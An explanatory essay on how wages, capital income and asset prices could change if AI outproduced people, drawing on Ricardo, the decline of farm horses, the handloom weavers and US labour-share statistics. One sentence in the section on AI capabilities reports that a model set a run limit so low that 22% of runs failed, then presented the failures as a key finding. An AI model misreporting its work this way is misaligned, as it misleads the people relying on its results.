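# How work, capital and assets would be revalued if AI outproduced people

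## How an economy sets the price of work, machines and assets

If AI systems could do most paid work more cheaply than people, wages would change, and so would profits, interest rates, share prices and the prices of houses and land, because they all depend on how scarce human work is. Economists have argued about parts of this problem since the early nineteenth century, when the machines were steam-powered. Power looms replaced weavers, but a good enough AI system could also replace the mill's bookkeeper, lawyer and engineer, and its earnings could pay for more AI systems.

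In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year. But a cheap machine does not always make people's work cheap. Calculators cost almost nothing, and accountants still earn good salaries. If AI can do paid work for less than people charge, what happens to the price of everything else?

How AI would change the value of work, capital and assets depends partly on what "value" means. The word has three senses that are easy to confuse. It can mean a market price, such as the wage for an hour of work or the rent on an acre of land. It can mean a share of an economy's total income, such as the share that goes to workers or landlords. It can also mean social esteem, the regard people have for a kind of work and the people who do it.

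Pay, share of income and esteem often diverge. A parent at home with small children earns no wage but may be held in great esteem. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after automation, point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots, and that this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in such a small part of the country's income. An hour's pay can double while workers' share of income halves, if output per worker quadruples. Economists have formulas for prices and shares but not for esteem, which follows pay only loosely.

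### Why pay tends to match what one more worker adds

Suppose a fifth baker would bring a bakery an extra $200 a day, after the cost of flour. The owner gains by hiring at any wage below $200. Other bakeries in town would gain too, so they bid against one another and the wage rises towards $200. It stops about there because a higher wage would exceed what the baker brings in. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal product of labour.

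A baker's wage depends on how much the last baker hired adds, however useful bakers are as a group. A sixth baker sharing the same ovens might add only $150. If the town has enough bakers for every shop to employ six, the going wage gradually falls to $150 for all of them, including those hired first.

The same reasoning applies to capital, which means everything productive other than human work, such as a barber's chair and scissors, a factory or a warehouse of computers. AI systems and the computers they run on count as capital when somebody owns them. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, describes how firms bid hard for equipment while it is scarce and offer less for each additional machine as machines become plentiful. The rent on a machine therefore tends to equal the value of what one more machine would add to production.

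Real markets depart from this rule. The only employer in a valley can pay workers less than they add, and a strong union can win them more. But the rule is still the usual starting point, and it shows the most direct effect of AI on pay. An employer who can rent a program to do a job for $20 a day has little reason to pay a person much more than that for the same job. Whether that person ends up poorer depends on what other work is available and what it pays, which depends on the whole economy.

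### Shares of income, and what decides them

The labour share is the part of an economy's income that people receive for work, as wages and benefits. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Trammell and Patel put the historical capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40%.

The capital share often doesn't rise when capital accumulates, because each unit of capital earns less as the units multiply. Trammell and Patel picture a desert where a small group owns all the oases. An owner who digs a new oasis raises his own income and slightly lowers the price of water. If all the owners dig until the desert is a swamp, they have many times more water to sell, but its price falls by an even larger factor. The owners then earn less in total, while everyone who drinks water is better off.

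When machines are useless without people to work them, extra machines add little, just as a third hammer adds little for somebody with two hands. Inputs that need each other in this way are called gross complements, and making one of them more plentiful lowers its share of income. Inputs that easily replace each other are gross substitutes, and the one that becomes more plentiful gains a larger share.

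The elasticity of substitution determines which of the two cases applies. In Albrecht's illustration, wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment relative to labour, so the elasticity is 20 divided by 10, or 2. Capital and labour are gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. At exactly one, the changes in quantity and price offset each other, and the shares of income going to capital and labour do not change.

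Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use the standard formula that builds this number in, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. A is the general level of technology, and a sets how heavily production relies on capital. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit adds to output, the capital share is aK^ρ divided by everything inside the square brackets.

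An example economy starts with A, K and L all equal to 1 and a equal to one third, so capital receives a third of income. Capital then grows tenfold while labour stays the same.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and K^ρ falls from 1 to 0.1. The bracket is then 0.7, and output is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Capital's term in the bracket is 1/30, which is 4.8% of 0.7, so capital receives 4.8% of output. Workers receive the other 95.2%, or 1.36. This is 104% more than the 0.67 they received before.

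With an elasticity of 2, ρ is one half, and K^ρ rises to the square root of ten, about 3.16. The bracket is then 1.72, and output is its square, 2.96. The capital share is now 61.3%. Workers receive the other 38.7% of a much larger output, so their pay rises by 72%, to 1.15.

The table adds two further cases, an elasticity of one and the extreme in which machines and people are perfectly interchangeable.

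| Elasticity | Output | Capital share (from 33.3%) | Wage | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +43% | 4.8% | +104% | −98% |
| 1 | +115% | 33.3% | +115% | −78% |
| 2 | +196% | 61.3% | +72% | −46% |
| Infinite | +300% | 83.3% | no change | no change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in machines cuts their owners' total income to a fifth of its former level. Labour has become a bottleneck, an input that must expand if output is to keep growing, so even unlimited capital could raise output by only 50% in this economy. At an elasticity of 2, output has no such ceiling, and the same increase in machines raises the owners' total income more than fivefold.

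Autor and Kausik cite studies that put the elasticity between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own estimate for the United States is 0.92. The French economist Thomas Piketty has argued that capital and labour have long been gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel think the evidence is against this, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the US. The table's row for an elasticity of 2 therefore describes no economy on record. It is a conjecture about what better machines would do, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make it true. Albrecht finds that plausible up to a point, but insists that a capital share of 100% requires much stronger assumptions than a rise to 60 or 70%. Models of full automation, in which machines can do every paid task, depend largely on those stronger assumptions.

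### A falling labour share and a rising wage

The labour share is about 95% in the row for 0.5 and about 39% in the row for 2, yet pay rises a lot in both. This is possible because the average wage equals the labour share times output per worker, an identity that Autor and Kausik state at the start of their argument. If the share falls from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises from $100 to $150, the wage rises from $60 to $75. If output per worker rises only to $110, the wage falls to $55. Economists call automation that displaces workers but barely raises output "so-so".

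The worked example only adds more machines of the same kind, but AI may also change which tasks need a person at all. That change would raise *a* in the formula, which can lower the wage even as output grows. Autor and Kausik study this sort of shift and show that, for a given amount of capital per worker, there can be a single labour share at which the wage is highest. An economy whose labour share is above that point can automate further, lower the share and raise average pay.

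They also estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all in this position. For the US, on their figures, a 1% fall in the labour share raises the wage by about 2.4%, and the long decline of the share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates deserve some caution because, unlike the identity, they depend on the unit in which capital is measured. The equation behind them contains the logarithm of the money value of capital per hour of work, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the size of the effect and possibly its direction.

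Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect wages to fall along with the labour share if the cause is a few firms gaining the power to charge more or pay less. Average wages can also rise while pay in particular trades collapses.

### The price of something that pays later

A house, a share or a bond is worth the present value of its future payments, which is what those payments are worth today. A payment is worth less today the later it comes, the higher the interest rate and the greater the risk that it never arrives. At 5% interest, $95.24 grows to $100 in a year, so a safe promise of $100 next year is worth $95.24 now. At the same rate, a safe $5 a year for ever is worth $5/0.05, or $100. If the payment rises to $8 and the interest rate to 10%, the price falls to $80. An AI boom that raised both profits and interest rates could therefore lower the price of some shares.

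Machines also depreciate, meaning they lose value each year as they wear out or as better ones appear. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and will be worth $10,000 less next year, while bonds pay 5%. The robot has to earn $15,000 in its first year, $5,000 to match the bond and $10,000 to cover the depreciation. If a better model will cut its resale value by $40,000 instead, it has to earn $45,000. Albrecht argues that AI is especially prone to depreciation, because the rapid progress that makes it a good replacement for people also makes last year's chips and models obsolete. Investors who expect this will pay less for those chips and models.

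### How far AI is from outproducing people

In late 2026 AI systems finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the best models had reached about a working week and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

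A week-long task in METR's tests is not the same as a week of somebody's job, for reasons given in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear right answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

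In November, Epoch AI tested six AI models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In an earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded each piece of work against the requirements a human employee would face, and the leading models met 65% of them. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing.

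Results are similar for freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on a real paid project is at least as good as a professional's. When the index began, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of 240 projects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer versions, reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

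So most of this work still needs a person to check and repair what the AI produces, and while that lasts, AI can make an hour of that person's work more valuable. The need for a person can shrink one task at a time. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

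## Ricardo's machine and the working horse

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, long believed that there would always be enough other work for people whose tasks machines took over. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, as Acemoglu and Johnson note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Two years later he took this back in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

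Ricardo explained his old view with stockings. Suppose new machinery lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but customers want only twice as many. The trade then needs only half its workers. Ricardo had assumed that the money that had paid the other half would still be there, and that its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. Wages would hold steady, and everybody would gain from cheaper stockings.

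### How a machine can use up the wage fund

His counterexample is a capitalist who uses £20,000 of capital to grow food and make other necessities. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 is in a stock of food and necessities that supports his workers for a year. He pays them £13,000 in wages, and they spend it all on his goods. During the year they produce £15,000 worth of new goods. He consumes £2,000 worth, a 10% profit on his capital, and has £13,000 worth left to support next year's workers.

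Then he sets half of them to building a machine. The workforce still costs him £13,000, but it now produces a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. He is no poorer, because his buildings, tools, machine and goods come to £22,000, which leaves £20,000 after he consumes his usual £2,000. But only £5,500 of that can support workers, so he has to dismiss more than half of them.

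| | Before | While building the machine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

With the machine, the remaining workers produce £7,500 a year, enough to cover their wages and the owner's profit. He has no reason to care that total output has halved, and he has a reason to want the machine if it makes goods cheaper, because the same profit then buys more. The labour share falls from 87% to 73%, but most of the workers' loss comes from the fall in output.

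In the small economies described by the formula above, extra capital never lowered wages. Ricardo's capitalist, however, adds no capital. He turns some of the capital that fed workers into a machine, which leaves less to feed them.

The example needs rather special conditions. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori rebuilt it with modern production theory and found two sets of assumptions under which it holds. Either the machine makes something that other industries don't depend on, or it makes a farm product without changing how people farm the marginal land, the poorest land worth cultivating. Ricardo claimed only that such a loss could happen.

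Ricardo also expected several things to limit the harm to workers. He had imagined a sudden invention to keep his example simple, but real inventions arrive gradually, and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings rather than the wage fund. Cheaper goods would let capitalists live as well as before while saving more, and they would soon use those savings to hire workers again. The rich would also take on more servants. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. But he expected the demand for labour to grow more slowly than capital.

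Ricardo's case for keeping machines at home depended on the premise that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and that it takes men to build it. This was safe to assume about a steam engine, but it would be false of AI systems that could do all paid work, including making more AI systems. In a letter of June 1821, Ricardo wrote that if machinery could do everything that labour did, "there would be no demand for labor".

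In the chapter's second example, horses replace the men. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he could grow more by giving the food of fifty of them to horses. When he makes the switch, some of the men lose their work unless the farm's income rises enough to support both the men and the horses. A century later, tractors replaced farm horses.

### The horse that cost more than it earned

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). USDA's *Horses and Mules* gives a census figure of 2.96 million for 1959, which is 89% lower.

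Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought that machines could displace workers as they had displaced horses. He made this comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. Leontief argued that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the worker was no more guaranteed another job than the horse had been. Lower wages could delay the machines, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But the delay would be temporary, because tractors would keep improving and a horse's rations could be cut only so far.

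One objection is that new technology had been good for horses until then. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on Leontief's comparison, describes how a horse could pull about fifty times as much along a canal as along a road, which made transport so cheap that people wanted far more of it. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, but only one did in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

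At first tractors were also only a partial substitute. Early models could plough but not weed between rows of crops, and a 1915 tractor sales booklet said farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. A tractor that could work among row crops came out in 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms had no job left that required a horse.

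Economists who doubt that machines can cause permanent unemployment often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is worse at everything can usefully do the job at which they are least bad. By this reasoning, horses should have become cheaper and stayed in work. The horse essay shows where the reasoning fails. Suppose a tractor can plough 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles, while a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles. A ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. To plough an acre, the tractor gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling and the horse gives up only 5. So the horse should plough, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

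If hauling pays 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse's acre is worth 50 cents a day to the farmer. If the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, even if it cost nothing to buy.

No price cut could save the working horse's job. A person who earns $20 an hour can offer to work for $15, but a horse received only its keep. Only its purchase price could fall much, and the farmer had to feed even a free horse. The human equivalent is a wage below the cost of the food, shelter and other things a person needs to keep working. Wages fall that low in some modern models of AI.

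Falling prices kept horses at work for a long time. Olmstead and Rhode found that the real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925. Feed became cheaper too, partly because tractors reduced demand for it. Lower prices slowed the spread of tractors, especially in the South, where California tractor dealers sent horses they had taken in part exchange.

Breeding collapsed first, and by 1931 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to maintain the number of horses. Breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a colt, and Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio of price to cost cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9%. Most of the older animals stayed on the farm. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports that inspected slaughterhouses took only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared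 from farms in 1940, but almost half by 1956, mostly for dog and cat food.

The cost of feed can't be the whole explanation, since tractors made feed cheaper. Readers of the horse essay raised this problem, and its author accepted that other costs must have mattered, such as stables, vets and the farmer's time. Government estimates cited by Olmstead and Rhode show that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours of field work a year, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. Cheap feed would not have been enough to save the horse, and cheap food might not be enough for a worker whose rent stayed high while wages fell.

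### People with votes, savings and other trades

Leontief did not think people had to share the horse's fate. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. Four years later he joked that if 20 million unemployed horses had been able to vote, Congress could have put them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He proposed shortening working hours and topping up wages with public money.

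People can also own the machines that replace them. Leontief's example was a prosperous Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier. At the going hourly rate, their labour was probably worth little more than before, but they lived much better on the income from their machinery. Timothy Taylor replied in *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2016) that roughly 90% of that family's neighbours had left farming in the meantime.

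Unlike horses, Britain's handloom weavers could learn another trade, move to another town and petition Parliament. At first, spinning machines made them prosperous. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 it took 300. Weavers still turned yarn into cloth by hand, mostly at home, so more yarn meant more work for them. Between 1780 and 1800 they reputedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

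Then the weavers' pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson cite average weekly earnings of 20 shillings in 1806, a little over 8 in 1820 and a little over 6 in 1830. After inflation, pay more than halved between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the good years. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

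Unlike the horses, the weavers grew in number, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and there were still about that many in the early 1830s. They could accept lower pay and longer hours, as horses could not. By some accounts they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, and they kept their jobs but lost most of their income.

Power looms probably caused less of the early part of this fall than people usually assume. Britain had only 2,400 in 1813, against 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay across the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and newcomers kept arriving. The machines became decisive later. By the mid-1820s a power loom worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000.

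Being able to retrain did not help weavers much, because there were few other jobs to take. Power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less. Machines already did most of the spinning. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work, although by 1820 factory hands earned a quarter more than weavers did. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on the historian E. P. Thompson, who described how weavers at home chose their own hours and worked beside their families. A weaver who entered the mill became a "hand", and for some the loss of standing and freedom mattered more than the extra pay.

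Hardly any of the weavers could vote, since fewer than 10% of British men could before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people for political reform in Manchester, which became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Ricardo was then a new member of Parliament and sat on its committee on poor relief. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind about machinery, though nobody has found exactly when this happened. The weavers' experience is good evidence that being able to retrain may not protect people, but we can't learn much from it about whether voting would, because so few of them could vote.

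Machines eventually raised wages. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, a reply to Leontief, credits the technology that the Luddites attacked with lifting most of humanity above subsistence for the first time. Acemoglu and Johnson agree that British wages rose, steadily from the mid or late 1830s and with widely shared gains after about 1850. That was late for a weaver who was 20 in 1806 and would be 64 by 1850. Economic historians still argue about the decades before the steady rise. Between 1770 and 1833, real wages across the whole economy rose by 21% on one leading estimate and 40% on another.

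Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the recovery was not automatic. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks in design, repair and office work, while workers won the vote and the right to form unions. The new tasks helped workers because machines of the time could not do them. If AI could learn each new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, workers would have to rely much more on their votes and on whatever they owned.

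Leontief's forecast of rising unemployment failed. The US rate was above 10% when he wrote in 1982, and Taylor counts several periods since then when it was 5.5% or lower. Steckel and White estimated in *Engines of Growth* (2012) that mechanised farming, though bad for horses, raised American GDP by more than 8%. Most people who left the land found other work. Leontief's prediction that automation would reduce labour's share of national income was more accurate.

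## The falling share of US income paid to workers

The US government publishes a quarterly measure of the labour share that covers nonfarm businesses and goes back to 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

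Workers' share of income, measured by an index on which 2017 equals 100, fell from 94.4 in the second quarter to 93.7 in the third, the newest reading, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). This is almost certainly another record low.

Most of the fall has come since 2000. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, puts workers' share of income at 63.9% at the start of that year, only about two points lower than in 1960. It has fallen another eleven points since. The averages in the table come from Scheid (2026).

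| Period | Labour share, businesses other than farms |
|---|---|
| End of 1960 | 66.2% |
| Average for the 1980s | 62.4% |
| Start of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

The bureau often revises these figures. Its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1% (Hiring Lab, 2026). A change of half a point between two quarters may therefore mean little, but a fall of eleven points is far too large to come from revisions.

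Workers' pay would have been 21% higher in the second quarter of 2026 if they had received 63.9% of the same output, though output might then have been different. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, questions the natural assumption that a falling share means income has moved from workers to owners.

### What the official figures count

Workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

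Gross domestic income is all the income that production in the country generates, including production by government, charities and farms. The 49.6% includes only what employees receive, so a self-employed plumber's earnings count as part of the country's income but not as pay. The bureau's 52.8% covers a narrower part of the economy and includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working.

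That estimate is rather crude because the bureau assumes that an hour of a self-employed person's work is worth the average hourly pay of employees. If employees average $40 an hour and the plumber works 2,000 hours, $80,000 of the plumber's income counts as pay and anything above that as capital income. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that this method accounted for about a third of the fall in workers' share up to then.

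Business owners can also change how they label their income. If a surgeon who owns a clinic takes $300,000 as profit instead of salary, the labour share falls even though the surgeon does the same operations for the same money. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, accepts that such changes explain part of the decline but says a downward trend remains after adjusting for them, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

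Housing affects the labour share of gross domestic income more than it affects the bureau's business measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Hardly any of this goes to workers, so when rents rise, the labour share falls even if every company pays its staff the same as before.

Neither measure subtracts depreciation. Suppose an economy earns $100, pays workers $55 and spends $15 replacing worn-out equipment. Workers receive 55% of gross income and 65% of the $85 left after depreciation. If firms switch to computers that wear out faster, depreciation might rise to $20 and workers' pay fall to $52. The gross labour share is then 52%, but workers still receive 65% of the remaining $80, so the owners' share of income after depreciation has not grown. AI chips lose value quickly, so subtracting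 depreciation is likely to matter more as firms buy more of them.

Employees received 51% of gross domestic income in early 2026 and corporate profits made up 12.1%, according to calculations by the journalist Greg Ip cited in WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). The rest includes depreciation, rent, interest, taxes on production and the income of the self-employed.

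But profits have recently grown much faster than pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that profit per unit of output at companies outside finance rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while labour cost per unit rose 0.4%.

### How machines take over tasks

The production formula described earlier treats all work as a single input. In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira instead modeled production as many separate tasks, some of which a machine has been invented to do in place of a worker. A firm buys the machine only if wages are high enough relative to its price, so an invention may spread in a rich country and go unused in a poor one.

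Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed this into the model that most economists now use to study automation. In a simple version, each task receives the same slice of total spending, however cheap it becomes. If machines do a fraction I of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1−I)

where K is again capital and L is labour. The labour share is simply 1 − I, the fraction of tasks that people do.

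Suppose the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40% to 50%, and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Because the average wage is the labour share times output per worker, output per worker has to rise by 20% to keep the wage the same.

Whether automating more tasks raises or lowers the wage depends on how much cheaper machines are than people. With one unit of capital per worker, a machine initially does a task for two thirds of what a person costs. Automating more tasks then raises output by only 2% and lowers the wage by 15%. With ten units per worker, a machine does a task for a fifteenth of what a person costs, and the same automation raises output by 28% and the wage by 7%.

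| Cost of a machine compared with a person | Labour share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | from 60% to 50% | +2% | −15% |
| One fifteenth | from 60% to 50% | +28% | +7% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because cheaper production makes the economy richer and so raises demand for the tasks that people still do. The first row of the table is a case of "so-so" automation because its productivity effect is tiny.

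New tasks can restore the labour share. A firm that automates its ledgers may hire data analysts and people to maintain the software. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) estimated that between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. On these figures, the smaller contribution from new tasks accounts for about a third of the decline in the net effect between the two periods.

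But they inferred task changes from each industry's labour share rather than counting tasks directly. They treated falls that wages and the cost of capital could not explain as displacement, and unexplained rises as new tasks. If a few firms came to dominate an industry and raised their prices, its labour share would fall, and the method would count that fall as automation.

The latest figures look more like the first row of the table than the second. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.2%. Hourly pay rose 3.7%, but consumer prices rose slightly faster, so real pay fell 0.1%. By contrast, Autor and Kausik found that the falling share had contributed to higher wages in the decades they studied. However, one year is a short time, and Roytburg (2026) notes in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* that oil prices had pushed up inflation that spring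 and summer.

### Cheaper machines, dominant firms and rising rents

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman showed in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) that the labour share also fell outside the US. It declined in 42 of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. They attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper capital goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more machines and fewer people. A later survey by Karabarbounis, which Jayakumar quotes in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026), found that the decline had continued and that by 2022 the US share was at its lowest since the Great Depression.

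Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute the fall in the labour share to cheaper machines. This explanation works only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, since cheaper machines would otherwise leave the labour share unchanged or raise it. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.25 by comparing countries where the price of capital goods had fallen by different amounts. Most other estimates are lower, including Autor and Kausik's.

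A second explanation is that business has shifted towards firms that pay a smaller share of their income to workers. Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay workers 70% of their income, and a few very productive ones pay 40%. If the productive firms grow from 20% of the industry's income to 40%, the industry's labour share falls from 64% to 58%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays.

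In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), Autor and four co-authors used census data on American companies from 1982 to 2012 to show that the labour share fell most in industries where the largest firms had increased their share of sales the most. Most of the fall came from sales moving to firms with a low labour share, while the share at the typical firm changed little. Cheaper computers alone can't easily explain this, because every firm could buy them.

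Large firms may have low labour shares because they automate more. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo studied French manufacturers in *Competing with Robots* (2020) and found that firms that bought robots reduced their labour share and grew at the expense of their rivals. Industry figures would then show both more automation and more concentration, and treating them as separate causes of the falling labour share would be misleading.

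*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) gives more direct evidence that automation can hurt workers. It compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. But industrial robots were still rare outside a few industries such as carmaking, so they can explain only a small part of the national decline in workers' share of income.

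Barr also lists workers' weaker bargaining power, and GDN Online names shrinking unions and globalisation. Elsby and colleagues found that competition from imports could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over about 25 years. Firms had moved the most labour-intensive parts of production abroad and kept the more machine-heavy parts at home. This would have lowered the American labour share even without any new machines.

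By contrast, Matthew Rognlie found in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) that housing accounted for all of the long-run rise in large rich economies' capital share since the 1940s, once depreciation was subtracted. Outside housing, the capital share fell until the 1970s and then recovered, with no clear upward trend over the whole period. He suspected that scarce land and building restrictions had made homes more expensive, which has little to do with machines replacing workers.

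Rognlie's result matters for understanding who gained as the labour share of total income fell. It explains much less of the fall from 66.2% to 52.8%, because that measure of the labour share leaves out owner-occupied homes. His data also end before the latest surge in profits.

The return on capital helps distinguish between these explanations. If the cause were cheap or plentiful machines, firms would keep buying them until the return fell to its usual level. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital outside the financial sector rose after the pandemic and was still unusually high in early 2026. That fits dominant firms or workers' weak bargaining power better, though a burst of automation could also raise returns until investment caught up.

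### Piketty's claim and the estimates against it

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argues that capital and labour have long been gross substitutes. He found that private capital in rich countries grew from about 2–3.5 years' worth of national income in 1970 to 4–7 years' worth in 2010. Capital's share of income also rose, from 15–25% to 25–30%.

Capital's share of income equals its value, measured in years of income, times its rate of return. Capital worth three years of income that earns 7% receives 21% of income. If capital doubles to six years of income and the return halves, the share stays at 21% and the elasticity is one. But if the return falls only to 4.2%, the share rises to 25%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4. Piketty used this reasoning to estimate an elasticity between 1.3 and 1.6.

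One objection is that Piketty measured capital by its market value. If house prices double, the value of capital rises even if no new houses are built, and that rise is no evidence of how easily machines replace people. Rognlie's work on housing suggests that such price increases were a large part of what Piketty measured.

Another objection is that, as capital accumulates, returns fall proportionally faster after depreciation than before it. Suppose machines earn 15% a year and lose 10% to wear, which leaves their owners 5%. If more machines push the gross return down to 12%, a fall of one fifth, the owners are left with 2%, a fall of three fifths. Piketty was describing income after depreciation, so his argument holds only if the elasticity before depreciation is well above one.

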